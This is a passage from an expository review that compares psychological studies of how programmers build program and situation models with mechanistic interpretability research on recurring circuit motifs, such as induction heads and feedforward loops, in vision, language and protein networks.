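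After the study period, they answered questions about control flow best, closely followed by data flow, and made more errors about function and states. This resembles the first study's result, although the program was longer and had some documentation, and they had ten times as much study time. After Pennington used their explanations to discount lucky guesses, the top group still had about 40 per cent of the questions wrong and the bottom group about 60 per cent.

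Their summaries also emphasised procedure. Pennington classified 57 per cent of the statements as procedural, 30 per cent as data flow and 13 per cent as function. One largely procedural summary described reading a file, comparing its records with a table and creating a new record if there was a match. A summary with many function statements began by describing the program as "computing area for cable accesses throughout a building". Most function statements were about real things such as cables and space, and most procedural ones were about files and searches.

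After the change, the programmers made the fewest errors on data flow and function, and more on control flow. The shift was greater among those who thought aloud, although they were about as accurate overall as the silent group. The shift did not differ reliably between the two languages or between the top and bottom groups.

### What could explain the shift

Pennington suggests that control flow organises the program model, and that people relate a program's functions to one another more easily when they think about the real objects involved. Working on the change would have given the programmers time and a reason to build a situation model. She calls this explanation speculative.

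The evidence for it is indirect. The comprehension questions tested whether people knew the program's functions, but not whether they thought about those functions in terms of cables. For example, one function question was whether the program created a report of "point numbers" that exceeded a "design index". The summaries are better evidence about how people thought, but Pennington could not analyse the second set in the same way, because programmers tended to refer back to their first summary and describe their changes. So all the evidence linking function to real-world language comes from before the shift.

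Data flow is also a problem for the theory. If it belongs to the situation model, part of that model was nearly as good as the program model after the first 45 minutes. But it isn't obvious that it belongs there, because a reader can follow `total` from line 7 to line 12 of the order-averaging program without knowing that the numbers are orders. The theory also doesn't explain why the programmers did relatively badly on control flow after the change, since a reader can have both models at once.

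The experiment also had no group that studied the program for another 30 minutes without modifying it. Pennington argues that extra time can't fully explain the shift, because thinking aloud increased it without adding time. This is a fair argument that the task had some effect, but it doesn't show how much of the shift came from modifying the program.

The questions may also have contributed. Everyone seems to have answered the same list first, and each list had only five questions of each kind. Pennington matched the lists, but matched lists can still differ in difficulty. When Burkhardt and colleagues prepared two matched lists for a later experiment, people did reliably worse on one of them in the first test, so it helped that they had varied the order. But unequal lists can't explain the difference between the silent programmers and those who thought aloud, because both groups answered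 the same questions.

There is separate evidence that the two kinds of knowledge can vary independently. According to the *Extended Online Appendix*, Teasley (1994) found that nonsense variable names impaired novices' knowledge of a program's function but not their lower-level knowledge, and made no difference to experienced programmers. The effect on novices makes sense if names such as `order` help a reader connect the code with the world.

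### Moving between the program and the world

Pennington recorded what the programmers said while thinking aloud, and analysed their strategies in a companion chapter. According to her final report on the project, the main difference between the best and worst comprehenders was that the best tended to use what she called cross-referencing. They moved between the program and the world it dealt with, using each to check the other. After working out a procedure, they would ask what it meant for the cables. If the answer made no sense, they went back to the code to find their mistake. They also used ideas about the cables to predict what the code should contain, then checked whether it did.

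A reader could do the same with the order-averaging program. While thinking about clients, they might ask what happens in a month when nobody orders anything. They would then check line 12 and find the division by zero.

The worst comprehenders mostly concentrated on either the code or its purpose. Some followed the code in great detail but rarely asked why it did what it did, and later made errors about its purpose. Others immediately inferred what the program was for from a variable name or a single action, which led to many errors and, in a few cases, to "rather fanciful stories". This was consistent with the summaries, in which 30 per cent of the bottom group's statements were too vague to refer to anything specific, compared with 14 per cent of the top group's. The bottom group also wrote slightly more about fine details.

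This is a plausible account of skilled reading, and it explains why neither model is enough alone. But only 20 people thought aloud, and the analysis was still in progress when Pennington wrote the final report. It is also unclear whether cross-referencing improves comprehension or whether people who already understand the code find it easier to connect it with the world. Comparing programmers trained to cross-reference with untrained ones would help to settle this.

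Shaft and Vessey (1998), as summarised in the *Extended Online Appendix*, found that some professionals changed how they read a program depending on whether they knew the field it served, while others read the same way regardless. Those who adapted formed representations that connected the program with its field.

### Object-oriented programs

Pennington suspected that FORTRAN and COBOL themselves led readers to learn a program's steps first. In object-oriented programs, programmers often name groups of data and operations after things in the world. If the language determines what readers learn first, they should develop the situation model earlier with object-oriented code.

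The C++ students in Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck's experiment fit this prediction. After studying each program for two minutes, they had a stronger program model for programs written as lists of steps and a stronger situation model for object-oriented programs, much like Pennington's professionals after making their change. The expected order therefore did not appear in the object-oriented programs, although a single test of each program can't show how the students' knowledge developed.

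The programs' subject matter may have contributed to the difference. The object-oriented programs were about a rectangle, a car and a washing machine. Two of the three lists of steps added or averaged unexplained numbers, and the third worked out change in coins. None of them required special knowledge, but a washing machine gives a reader more of a situation to imagine than a list of integers does.

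Two later experiments with novices, both from 1999, suggest that the advantage is limited. The *Extended Online Appendix* reports that in one, Wiedenbeck and Ramalingam again found a stronger situation model among less advanced object-oriented programmers and a stronger program model among less advanced procedural programmers. More advanced novices had a balance of both models, whichever style they had learned. In the other experiment, which they ran with Sarasamma and Corritore, object-oriented novices had the stronger situation model for a short program but not for a long one. Procedural novices still showed the program model's advantage on the long program.

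Burkhardt, Détienne and Wiedenbeck tested more experienced people in *Mental Representations Constructed by Experts and Novices in Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*. They recruited 30 professionals and 21 advanced students with little object-oriented experience. Participants spent 35 minutes studying about 550 lines of C++ that managed staff, students and courses at a small university, then answered questions. They next spent 90 minutes either writing comments for a future maintainer or reusing parts of the code in a program for a library, and answered a second set of questions.

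The researchers divided the situation model into two parts. The static part covered the program's goals, its objects and the relations between them. The dynamic part covered data flow and how objects used one another's operations. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of six, where guessing would give three.

| Part of the situation model | After study | After the task |
|---|---|---|
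| Static | 4.57 | 4.90 |
| Dynamic | 3.38 | 3.85 |
| Both together | 4.17 | 4.55 |

Scores for the program model averaged 3.55 over the two tests and did not improve reliably. Burkhardt and colleagues concluded that the situation model was better developed than the program model even at the first test, contrary to Pennington's account, in which the program model forms first.

The static questions account for this difference, since people did no better on the dynamic questions than on those about the program model. Some static questions were also very unlike Pennington's. One asked whether the program defined a "Schedule" class (the code that defines a kind of object). Someone could answer that by remembering a name in the text, without knowing how the university used its schedules. The result for goals is more relevant. People answered questions about goals and objects fastest, which suggests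 that they had this information readily available.

In their fuller analysis of the experiment in 2002, Burkhardt and colleagues withdrew the direct comparison because they had no way to make the two sets of questions equally difficult. The experiment therefore doesn't show which model was stronger. Pennington's comparisons have the same problem, though Burkhardt and colleagues thought it less serious with her smaller and simpler programs.

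Comparisons within one model are safer. Among people who wrote comments, experts scored 78 per cent on the situation model and novices 69 per cent, but both scored about 62 per cent on the program model. Novices who reused the code improved from 63 to 75 per cent on the situation model, but did not improve comparably on the program model. Experts who reused it did not show this pattern, perhaps because they already knew enough about the original program to do the task. These results support Pennington's idea that a demanding task can help people build a situation model, at least if they don't already have one.

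Other evidence also suggests that object-oriented experts don't start with the program model. *The Effect of Object-Oriented Programming Expertise in Several Dimensions of Comprehension Strategies* reports strong evidence that experts read from the top down, guided by their inferences. Novices did so less and relied more on following the program's execution. In the 1999 experiment by Corritore and Wiedenbeck that also tested procedural experts, object-oriented experts formed a strong situation model first and developed their program model with repeated exposure, the reverse of Pennington's order. The procedural experts didn't follow her order either, since they had both models after the first study period.

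### Prolog, Pascal and spreadsheets

Two earlier experiments fit Pennington's order better. In the first, Bergantz and Hassell (1991) recorded experts thinking aloud as they read a program in Prolog, a language in which programmers state facts and rules instead of listing steps. As Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck describe it, the experts concentrated first on data structures and later on function. Bergantz and Hassell counted data structures as part of the program model, so their result matched Pennington's order. But Burkhardt and colleagues counted objects, which are partly data structures, as part of the situation model. If Bergantz and Hassell had done the same, their result would have looked much less favourable to Pennington.

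In the second experiment, also from 1991, Corritore and Wiedenbeck tested novices on short Pascal programs and a longer one. The program model dominated for both, and the novices made especially many errors about the longer program's function. This is consistent with the program model forming first, but the novices may have stopped there because they lacked the knowledge to go further.

In Navarro-Prieto and Cañas's comparison, the order held for the C programmers but not for the spreadsheet users, who concentrated on data flow. The experiment used a primed recognition test, as in Pennington's first study, and a task in which people grouped parts of the program. According to the *Extended Online Appendix*, the spreadsheet users developed their knowledge of control flow and data flow equally well.

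It is less clear what this means for the situation model. A spreadsheet formula names the cells its data come from, so readers can see data flow in the text, and someone who learns it first could be said to have started with the text. The claim that the program model comes first would then hold, but only if the program model can contain whatever a notation makes obvious. To keep the claim testable, researchers would have to decide what belongs to each model before seeing the results, and ask separately about the world outside the program.

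Green and Navarro (1995) had people study a program in fragments and rate how closely pairs of fragments were related. The *Extended Online Appendix* reports that people's representations matched the program's goals for textual languages, its objects for spreadsheets, and both for visual languages, in which programmers work with diagrams. The result for textual languages doesn't fit the idea that control flow dominates after initial study. But asking people to judge how closely two fragments are related may itself make them think about the fragments' purpose.

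### Larger programs and recent work

Studies of maintenance work give more reason to doubt a fixed order. The *Extended Online Appendix* lists several by von Mayrhauser and Vans, who recorded experienced programmers thinking aloud as they worked on existing software. The programmers switched frequently between a program model, a situation model and a third, more general model of the program's field. Those adapting large-scale software concentrated on the third model, while those adding features spent more of their effort on the other two.

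Parkin (2004) used software to track programmers' actions and found that those fixing faults started from the top down and developed a general understanding before a program model. Those adding features turned to the code sooner. Programmers doing such work often already know something about the program or its field, which Pennington's programmers mostly did not. The order she found may therefore describe how people read unfamiliar procedural code better than how they read code in general.

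Recent work still uses the distinction. In its review of reading strategies, *GazePrinter* places both models within von Mayrhauser and Vans's account and suggests that programmers may use them when reading code that is completely new to them. It also notes that the same person may read a program from the bottom up the first time and from the top down later, and that program size may matter.

The *GazePrinter* experiment showed that reading order is easy to influence. When 40 novices worked on unfamiliar programs with many files, marks showing where experts had looked led the novices to follow a path through the files closer to the experts' own. The experiment did not test which model comes first, and the order in which people open files is not the order in which they come to understand them. To find the order of understanding for a program of this size, researchers would need to question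 readers repeatedly during their first hours with the code.

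## Recurring patterns in the circuits of trained networks

Psychologists have to infer what a programmer has stored from recall, errors and reaction times, whereas researchers who study a trained neural network can read every number inside it, switch off any part and run the same input again. This allows much more direct experiments, though it hasn't settled what a network's basic units are. Researchers in this field, now called mechanistic interpretability, try to explain what a network does by how its parts work together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to work in the 1980s on how networks represent concepts.

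### Features, circuits and ablation

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. In a typical vision network, a neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. This output is called the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs its task well, so nobody decides in advance what a particular neuron will respond to.

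A feature is a direction in a network's activations that researchers take to represent one property of the input. In the simplest case, the direction is a single neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a different angle. As they rotated an image that activated one of these neurons, that neuron's activation gradually fell and the activation of the neuron for the next angle rose. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

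Other neurons respond to things that have little in common. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A feature may therefore be a combination of neurons, such as 0.6 times one neuron's activation plus 0.8 times another's. If their activations are 5 and 10, the feature's value is 3 + 8 = 11.

A circuit is a subgraph of a trained network, made of connected components or features, that carries out some computation. One circuit in InceptionV1 connects simple curve detectors in an early layer to better ones in a later layer. The weights between an early detector and a later one form a five-by-five grid, with one weight for each relative position in the image. When both detect curves at the same angle, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later detector responds most when the early one detects short pieces of curve along it. Early detectors for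 the opposite angle have negative weights there, so they reduce the later detector's activation.

Ablation means removing or neutralising part of a network to see how its behaviour changes. Researchers usually set the part's activation to zero or replace it with its average over many inputs. Removing a large part of any network is likely to do some harm, so careful experimenters also remove randomly chosen parts of the same size for comparison. Researchers can also ablate everything except a circuit to test whether it can perform a task on its own, since a circuit can be necessary without being sufficient.

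### Circuit motifs in a vision network

Olah and colleagues noticed the same abstract patterns in many of the circuits they examined. They called these patterns circuit motifs, a term they took from biology, and gave three examples from InceptionV1.

One recurring pattern is equivariance, in which a network has several transformed copies of a feature. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes ten curve detectors that together cover the full circle of orientations. Rotating the image by a tenth of a turn shifts the activations by about one detector. The weights that produce these detectors are also rotated copies of one another. Other families of neurons detect the same thing at different sizes, in different colours or in mirror image, although some families are missing copies.

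Another motif is unioning over cases. InceptionV1 has one pathway for left-facing dog heads and another for right-facing ones. The two run in parallel over three layers and inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast between them. They then converge on neurons that respond to heads facing either way. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have simply responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

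The last of the three is superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over neurons that mainly do something else. A neuron in one layer of InceptionV1 detects cars from wheels at the bottom of an area and windows at the top. The next layer spreads this car feature across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves neurons, and works because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can still tell them apart.

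These examples are different kinds of thing. Unioning over cases is a pattern of connections that one could draw as a small diagram. Equivariance is a relation between several similar circuits, and superposition is a way of fitting many features into a limited number of neurons. Olah and colleagues did not count how often each motif occurred or give a rule for deciding whether a circuit contained one, so their motifs depend on the researchers' judgement, much as the early lists of programming plans did.

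They nevertheless thought that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits, because understanding a motif makes it easier to understand every circuit that contains it. They wanted to understand more circuits well first. They also suspected that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Curve detectors, for example, appeared in all four of the vision networks they illustrated. They called this evidence anecdotal, and it concerned only simple features from early layers.

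Their work on equivariance includes a better test. They trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. If InceptionV1's families of neurons were rotated copies of single features, the new network should have learned similar features. It did, including curve detectors and detectors for the way fur parts, although it classified images very badly.

### How an induction head continues a repeated sequence

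The induction head is one of the best-studied patterns in language models. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and its components add information to these lists layer by layer. Components called MLP blocks process the information at one token's position, and those called attention heads move information from one position to another.

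An attention head calculates a query for the current position and a key for each position it can read from. It then copies information mainly from the positions whose keys match the query best. Each key depends on what earlier layers have added at that position, so one head can affect where a later head reads.

Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. The natural continuation is C, because C followed B last time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains how at least two attention heads in different layers can produce this continuation. A head in an early layer marks each position with the token before it, as the table shows.

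| Position | Token | Mark from the early head | Does the mark match the current token, B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None | No |
| 2 | B | Follows A | No |
| 3 | C | Follows B | Yes |
| 4 | A | Follows C | No |
| 5 (current) | B | Follows A | No |

The induction head is in a later layer, and its keys include the early head's marks. At position 5, its query amounts to "follows B". Position 3 is the best match, so the head copies the token there, C, and makes it a more likely prediction. Without the marks, the induction head could find the previous B but not the token after it.

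The circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens are. The same weights can continue a repeated name, a line of a song or a variable name in a program. The circuit can also give conflicting results. Suppose a model splits `average_all` and `average_active` each into two tokens, with `average` as the first. At `print average` on line 13 of the order-averaging program, the earlier text contains `average` followed once by `_all` and once by `_active`. An induction head that matches only one token would support both, and other parts of the model would have to determine which is right.

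Real induction heads don't have to rely on exact matches. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) compares them with older language models that predict a word by counting what followed the previous few words elsewhere. When a sequence has not appeared before, these older models often fall back on a shorter one. The paper proves that a two-layer induction circuit can do something similar. When its attention weights are very large, it relies on exact matches, and when they are smaller, partial matches also have some influence. The proof does not show how a particular trained model uses the circuit.

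According to *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads in 2021. A year later, Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without further training. They observed that induction heads appear during training at about the time in-context learning suddenly improves. This timing suggests a link, but many other things change during training. In 2025, Crosbie and Shutova provided more direct evidence by showing that ablating the strongest induction heads made models significantly worse at learning from examples.

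*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found induction heads in all eight small models it tested. It scored heads by how consistently they matched repeated sequences. The best head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98, while a random head scored about 0.01. It also ablated the best head in each model and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads. The results implicated the induction circuit in the models' ability to copy a sequence from the prompt.

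The MLP block in the same layer as the induction head mattered at least about as much as the head did. In the smallest model, ablating the block reduced the copying score by 2.16, while ablating the head reduced it by 1.41. The usual description of two cooperating heads therefore leaves out parts that the behaviour needs. Models with higher induction scores also tended to gain more from context, but this relation was not reliable with only eight models.

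The training data affect how quickly the pattern forms. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced the growth of induction heads to particular training texts and found that highly repetitive ones, mostly in the markup languages LaTeX and XML, sped it up considerably. Strengthening the heads this way also improved in-context learning. The faster growth makes sense because markup often repeats the same sequences, and a mechanism that continues repeated sequences reduces the model's errors on such text.

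### How biologists count motifs

Researchers identify induction heads by their function. Biologists who study networks of genes or neurons often have only a map of the connections, so they find motifs by counting small patterns of connections and checking whether any are more common than expected by chance.

*Network Motifs* (Milo, 2002) applied this method to networks from biology and engineering. A program counted how often each of the 13 possible patterns of arrows connecting all three nodes in a group appeared. It then made 1,000 randomised versions of most of the networks, shuffling the connections but keeping the number of arrows into and out of each node, because a node with many connections will form some patterns by accident. For four-node patterns, the randomised versions also kept the counts of all the three-node patterns, so that a common small pattern could not make a larger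 one look unusually common.

The strength of the result is a z-score:

z = (observed count − mean count in randomised networks) / standard deviation in randomised networks

The standard deviation measures how much the count typically varies from one randomised network to another. A z-score of 2 means the real count is two standard deviations above the average count in the randomised networks.

One of the patterns is the feedforward loop. Node X has arrows to Y and Z, and Y has an arrow to Z, so X affects Z both directly and through Y. In the network for the bacterium *E. coli*, the nodes are genes, and an arrow means that one gene produces a protein that regulates another. The table gives Milo's counts for *E. coli* and two other networks.

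| Network | Nodes | Arrows | Feedforward loops | In randomised networks | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes of *E. coli* | 424 | 519 | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 252 | 509 | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| An electronic circuit | 10,383 | 14,240 | 424 | 2 ± 2 | 285 |

The rounded figures for *E. coli* give a z-score of (40 − 7) / 3 = 11 instead of 10 because Milo calculated the score before rounding. Another motif in *E. coli* was the bi-fan, a four-node pattern in which two genes each regulate the same two others. It occurred 203 times, against 47 ± 12 by chance, for a z-score of 13.

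Milo found that feedforward loops become much rarer in randomised networks as the networks grow, while their frequency in real ones stays about the same. A larger network can therefore have a much higher z-score even if the loop is no more common in it, so the scores don't show that the loops are over 20 times as important in the electronic circuit as in the bacterium. In the table, the worm has more loops than *E. coli* but a lower score, because chance alone would produce most of the worm's loops.

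Feedforward loops were rarer than expected in food webs, where an arrow connects a predator with its prey. Milo suggested that networks that process information tend to share certain motifs, while those that carry energy have others. A feedforward loop may filter out brief signals. If Z responds only when both X and Y are active, a short signal from X will end before Y builds up, so Z won't respond.

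A feedforward loop works in this way only if the direct effect of X on Z has the same sign as the indirect effect through Y. *Structural Motif Enumeration* quotes the usual definition, under which such a loop is coherent. About 85 per cent of the feedforward loops in *E. coli* are coherent.

A z-score can't show what a pattern is for, and Milo acknowledged that a useful pattern might be too rare for the method to find. Talpir and Schneidman tested the value of small patterns more directly in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026). They trained networks with all 4,096 ways of connecting four artificial neurons on each of the 65,536 functions that turn four yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. Networks in which two or three neurons formed a cycle could generally compute more functions, and were often the simplest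 that could compute a given function.

This is better evidence of usefulness than a count because it compares what networks can do with and without the pattern. But it doesn't apply directly to transformers. While a transformer calculates its next token, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so its components cannot form cycles.

### Feedforward loops in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported feedforward loops in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. To trace how the model produced an answer, the researchers built a replacement model that approximates the original's neurons with 30 million features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They drew an attribution graph for each prompt. The graph's nodes are mainly features, and its connections show how strongly one affects another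 on that prompt. The researchers removed the weakest nodes and connections and grouped related features by hand.

In one example, the model had to complete a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the correct answer, "Austin". The researchers checked this by changing activations in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

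The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Both routes made "Austin" more likely, so they formed a coherent feedforward loop. The Texas features likewise supported "Austin" both directly and through features that promote that word. Lindsey and colleagues often found that one feature influenced another through several paths of different lengths, and they noted the similarity to the motif biologists had described.

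They presented this as a general observation and did not count the loops or compare them with randomised graphs. In a graph without cycles, any three nodes that are all connected must form a feedforward loop, because the only other arrangement of the arrows is a cycle. Finding many such loops in a transformer may therefore only mean that many of its features are connected. A fair test would compare the real graph with randomised graphs that keep the order of the layers. Milo's method allows cycles to form, so it could make the loops look more unusual than they are.

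The researchers' tools may also have affected the number of loops. Lindsey and colleagues note that their type of replacement model makes connections that skip layers much more prominent, and such a connection is often the direct path in a feedforward loop. The number of loops would also depend on how many weak connections they removed. They gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successful cases.

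Even if the loops are as common as they seem, they may not have the same use as in bacteria. The model calculates each token in a single pass through its layers, so it has no brief signals to ignore. The direct route from Dallas to Austin may just be an association learned from texts that mention both cities, which the model has in addition to a more general method for finding capitals.

In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin linked features that tended to be active at the same time in each of two small Gemma 3 models from Google, and analysed the resulting networks with methods from neuroscience. These networks cover many more texts than an attribution graph for one prompt. But two features can be active together without either affecting the other, so this method can't identify feedforward loops.

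### Which parts recur within a task

A motif is an abstract pattern, so two circuits can have the same motif without sharing a single neuron. Whether a network reuses the same parts for different inputs or tasks is a separate question, and early results suggested that it often does. Merullo and colleagues (2024) compared two circuits in the model GPT-2 Medium, one for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and one for a task about the colours of objects. They found that 78 per cent of the attention heads were the same, and interpreted this as a sign that the tasks share an algorithm.

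In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) pointed out that a shared part might instead be one the model needs for everything. They studied five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic, sentences like the one about Mary and John, and school science questions. For each task, they used 1,000 prompts to find circuits and 200 others to test them.

To find the circuit for one prompt, they compared it with a slightly altered prompt that had a different answer, and estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the difference. They kept the 10 per cent of parts with the highest scores. The circuit for a whole task consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the task's 1,000 single-prompt circuits. They measured reuse as the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. If a prompt's circuit had 50 parts and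 44 were also in the task's circuit, its reuse would be 88 per cent.

They did all this twice, once with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and once with individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. They also scored the parts with two methods, so the table has two figures for each result.

| | Whole components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Number in each model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
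| Median reuse within a task | 88.6% and 78.4% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when they ablated a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

Whole components therefore recur from one prompt to the next, while most neurons do not. Part of the reason must be that an MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two prompts can use the same block without using the same neurons in it. This explanation also fits the last row, where ablating one task's components harmed the other tasks almost as much as that task, whereas ablating its neurons mainly harmed that task.

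Reuse was also a poor guide to importance. On the logic task, the same components recurred on most prompts, but ablating them did little more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and type. Few neurons recurred, but ablating them often greatly reduced accuracy. A component may recur because it does something routine that has little effect on the answer.

Li and Subramani examined the 17 components that all six tasks shared in Llama-3.2-3B, which were 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head attended mostly to the start-of-text token, whatever the prompt contained. The other two attended to the words that mattered for the task, which suggests a general role in finding relevant information. For these components, at least, overlap between two tasks is weak evidence that the tasks share an algorithm.

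Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that addition did not share with another task, the model lost 95 per cent of its accuracy on addition and an average of 25 per cent on the other tasks. So some whole components can be fairly specific to a task.

The scoring method had a surprisingly large effect. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no shared parts) to 1 (identical circuits). With one of the methods, the circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the method could therefore alter a circuit more than changing the task. The contrast between components and neurons is more reliable, since both methods produced it.

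### Transfer between variants of a task

Another way to test reuse is to find a circuit with one version of a task and see whether it can perform another version by itself. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) did this with three models and 32 variants of four tasks in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. The variants required the same kind of answer but differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. For example, a sentence about who gave what to whom might mention three people instead of two.

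For each variant, the researchers used 600 prompts to find a circuit containing 5 per cent of the model's connections. They neutralised all the other connections and measured faithfulness, or how strongly the circuit still favoured the right answer. A score of 1 means the circuit did as well as the whole model, and 0 means it did no better than a model without the circuit. They then tested each circuit on 200 prompts from the other variant in its pair. A circuit failed to transfer if it scored lower than that variant's own circuit by more than chance could explain.

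| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in a given box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. In most of the rest, one variant's circuit worked for the other variant, but not vice versa. The circuit that works for both may contain everything the other variant needs and something more, or the two circuits may be different mechanisms that partly overlap.

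One of the large failures was in the box task, where the prompt lists several objects and their boxes, then asks what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overlap between circuits for different positions also fell steadily as the positions got further apart. This suggests that the model does not use one fixed procedure to look up an object in a list.

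The overall figure of 43 is not a general rate of reuse, because 101 of the 136 pairs came from the box task. Even a small loss also counts as a failure if it is too large to be chance. The result for repeated sequences is more encouraging for the idea of a reusable pattern, because induction heads perform this task and all nine pairs transferred both ways, but the task had only three variants.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in the usual way of finding circuits. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts with box prompts, the standard method returned a single circuit that worked well for both (faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes). Yet the circuits found for each task separately scored close to zero or below when tested on the other task. A circuit that performs well on a set of prompts may therefore combine several mechanisms, and earlier researchers who found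 one circuit per task could easily have missed this.

These swaps are compatible with Li and Subramani's finding that the component circuits of unrelated tasks overlap heavily, because the two studies ran different tests. Li and Subramani removed circuits, while Rai and colleagues kept a circuit and removed everything else. If two tasks need the same MLP blocks, ablating those blocks will harm both. But a circuit for one task can still fail at the other because it lacks the connections that only the other task needs.

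*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) shows how much the number of circuits counted can depend on the chosen similarity threshold. Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, then ranked Gemma-2-2B's connections by their importance on each subtask. When two subtasks counted as equivalent if their rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, there were about five families of subtasks. A threshold of 0.4 produced only one family, and as the threshold approached 1, each subtask became a separate family.

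The families were still somewhat related to behaviour. The model was generally better at sums with a longer first number than at sums with a longer second number, by more than 20 percentage points in some cases, and the two kinds of sum were in different families. A system that used one general method for addition should do equally well whichever number comes first. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) takes this idea further by using a circuit found in advance to predict whether a model will solve individual problems in a new format.

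### When the same part does different work

The same component may do different things in different tasks. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) tested this by keeping the facts in a prompt constant and changing only the instruction. The prompt stated whether there were arrows from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. The model had to report either whether a path led from A through B to C or whether an arrow led directly from A to C.

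Researchers slightly changed the output of one attention head and measured the effect on later parts of the model. In one small model, the effect of an early head on a later one more than doubled when the instruction changed from the path to the direct arrow. In two larger models, editing an early activation could make the model answer a different question from the one in the prompt. The same later heads then responded to different facts. So showing that two tasks use the same heads doesn't establish that they share a computation.

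Other heads are more consistent. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studied a type of head that represents the task a prompt calls for. On average, two different styles of prompt shared 73 per cent of these heads, which produced the same outputs for both. Related tasks also shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that researchers should not assume that reuse will or won't occur in a new setting, which seems right given the mixed results.

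### Induction heads in protein models

Induction heads also appear in models trained on proteins instead of human language. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) examined two such transformers, ESM-3 and ESM-C. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the models learn to fill in hidden ones. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, so a model can often find the hidden amino acid by looking at the other copy. This is harder when mutations have made the two copies differ.

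The researchers tested three kinds of repeat: identical copies in random sequences, identical copies in natural proteins, and imperfect copies in natural proteins. ESM-3 filled in the hidden amino acid correctly in more than 99 per cent of cases with identical copies and in 79 per cent of cases with imperfect ones. The researchers then found a circuit for each kind, using only cases the model got right.

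The three circuits had many components in common, but transfer between them went mainly one way. The circuit for imperfect copies worked fully on both kinds of identical copy, while the circuits for identical copies did not fully work on imperfect ones. It was also larger, with about 17 per cent of the components instead of 14. This is a clearer case of one-way transfer than most of those Rai and colleagues found, because the harder task includes the easier one and the larger circuit contained most of the components of the smaller ones.

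The circuit for imperfect copies reliably included 149 of ESM-3's 1,152 attention heads. Most of these heads read from positions at a fixed distance, like the early head in a language model that reads from the previous token. Others read mainly from particular amino acids, and a small group were induction heads, which read from the matching position in the other copy and passed on information about the amino acid there. Some neurons responded to groups of amino acids with similar chemistry, which presumably helps the model match copies that mutations have changed.

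The protein models therefore combine a pattern known from language models with parts specific to proteins. This is good evidence that induction heads don't depend on anything specific to language, and it fits Olah and colleagues' suspicion that similar circuits form in different networks. However, all the models in which these researchers found induction heads are transformers, and both texts and proteins contain many repeated sequences, so the experiments don't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data. Training other kinds of network on the same repetitive sequences, and transformers on sequences without repeats, would help separate the two.

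## How far circuit motifs correspond to programming plans

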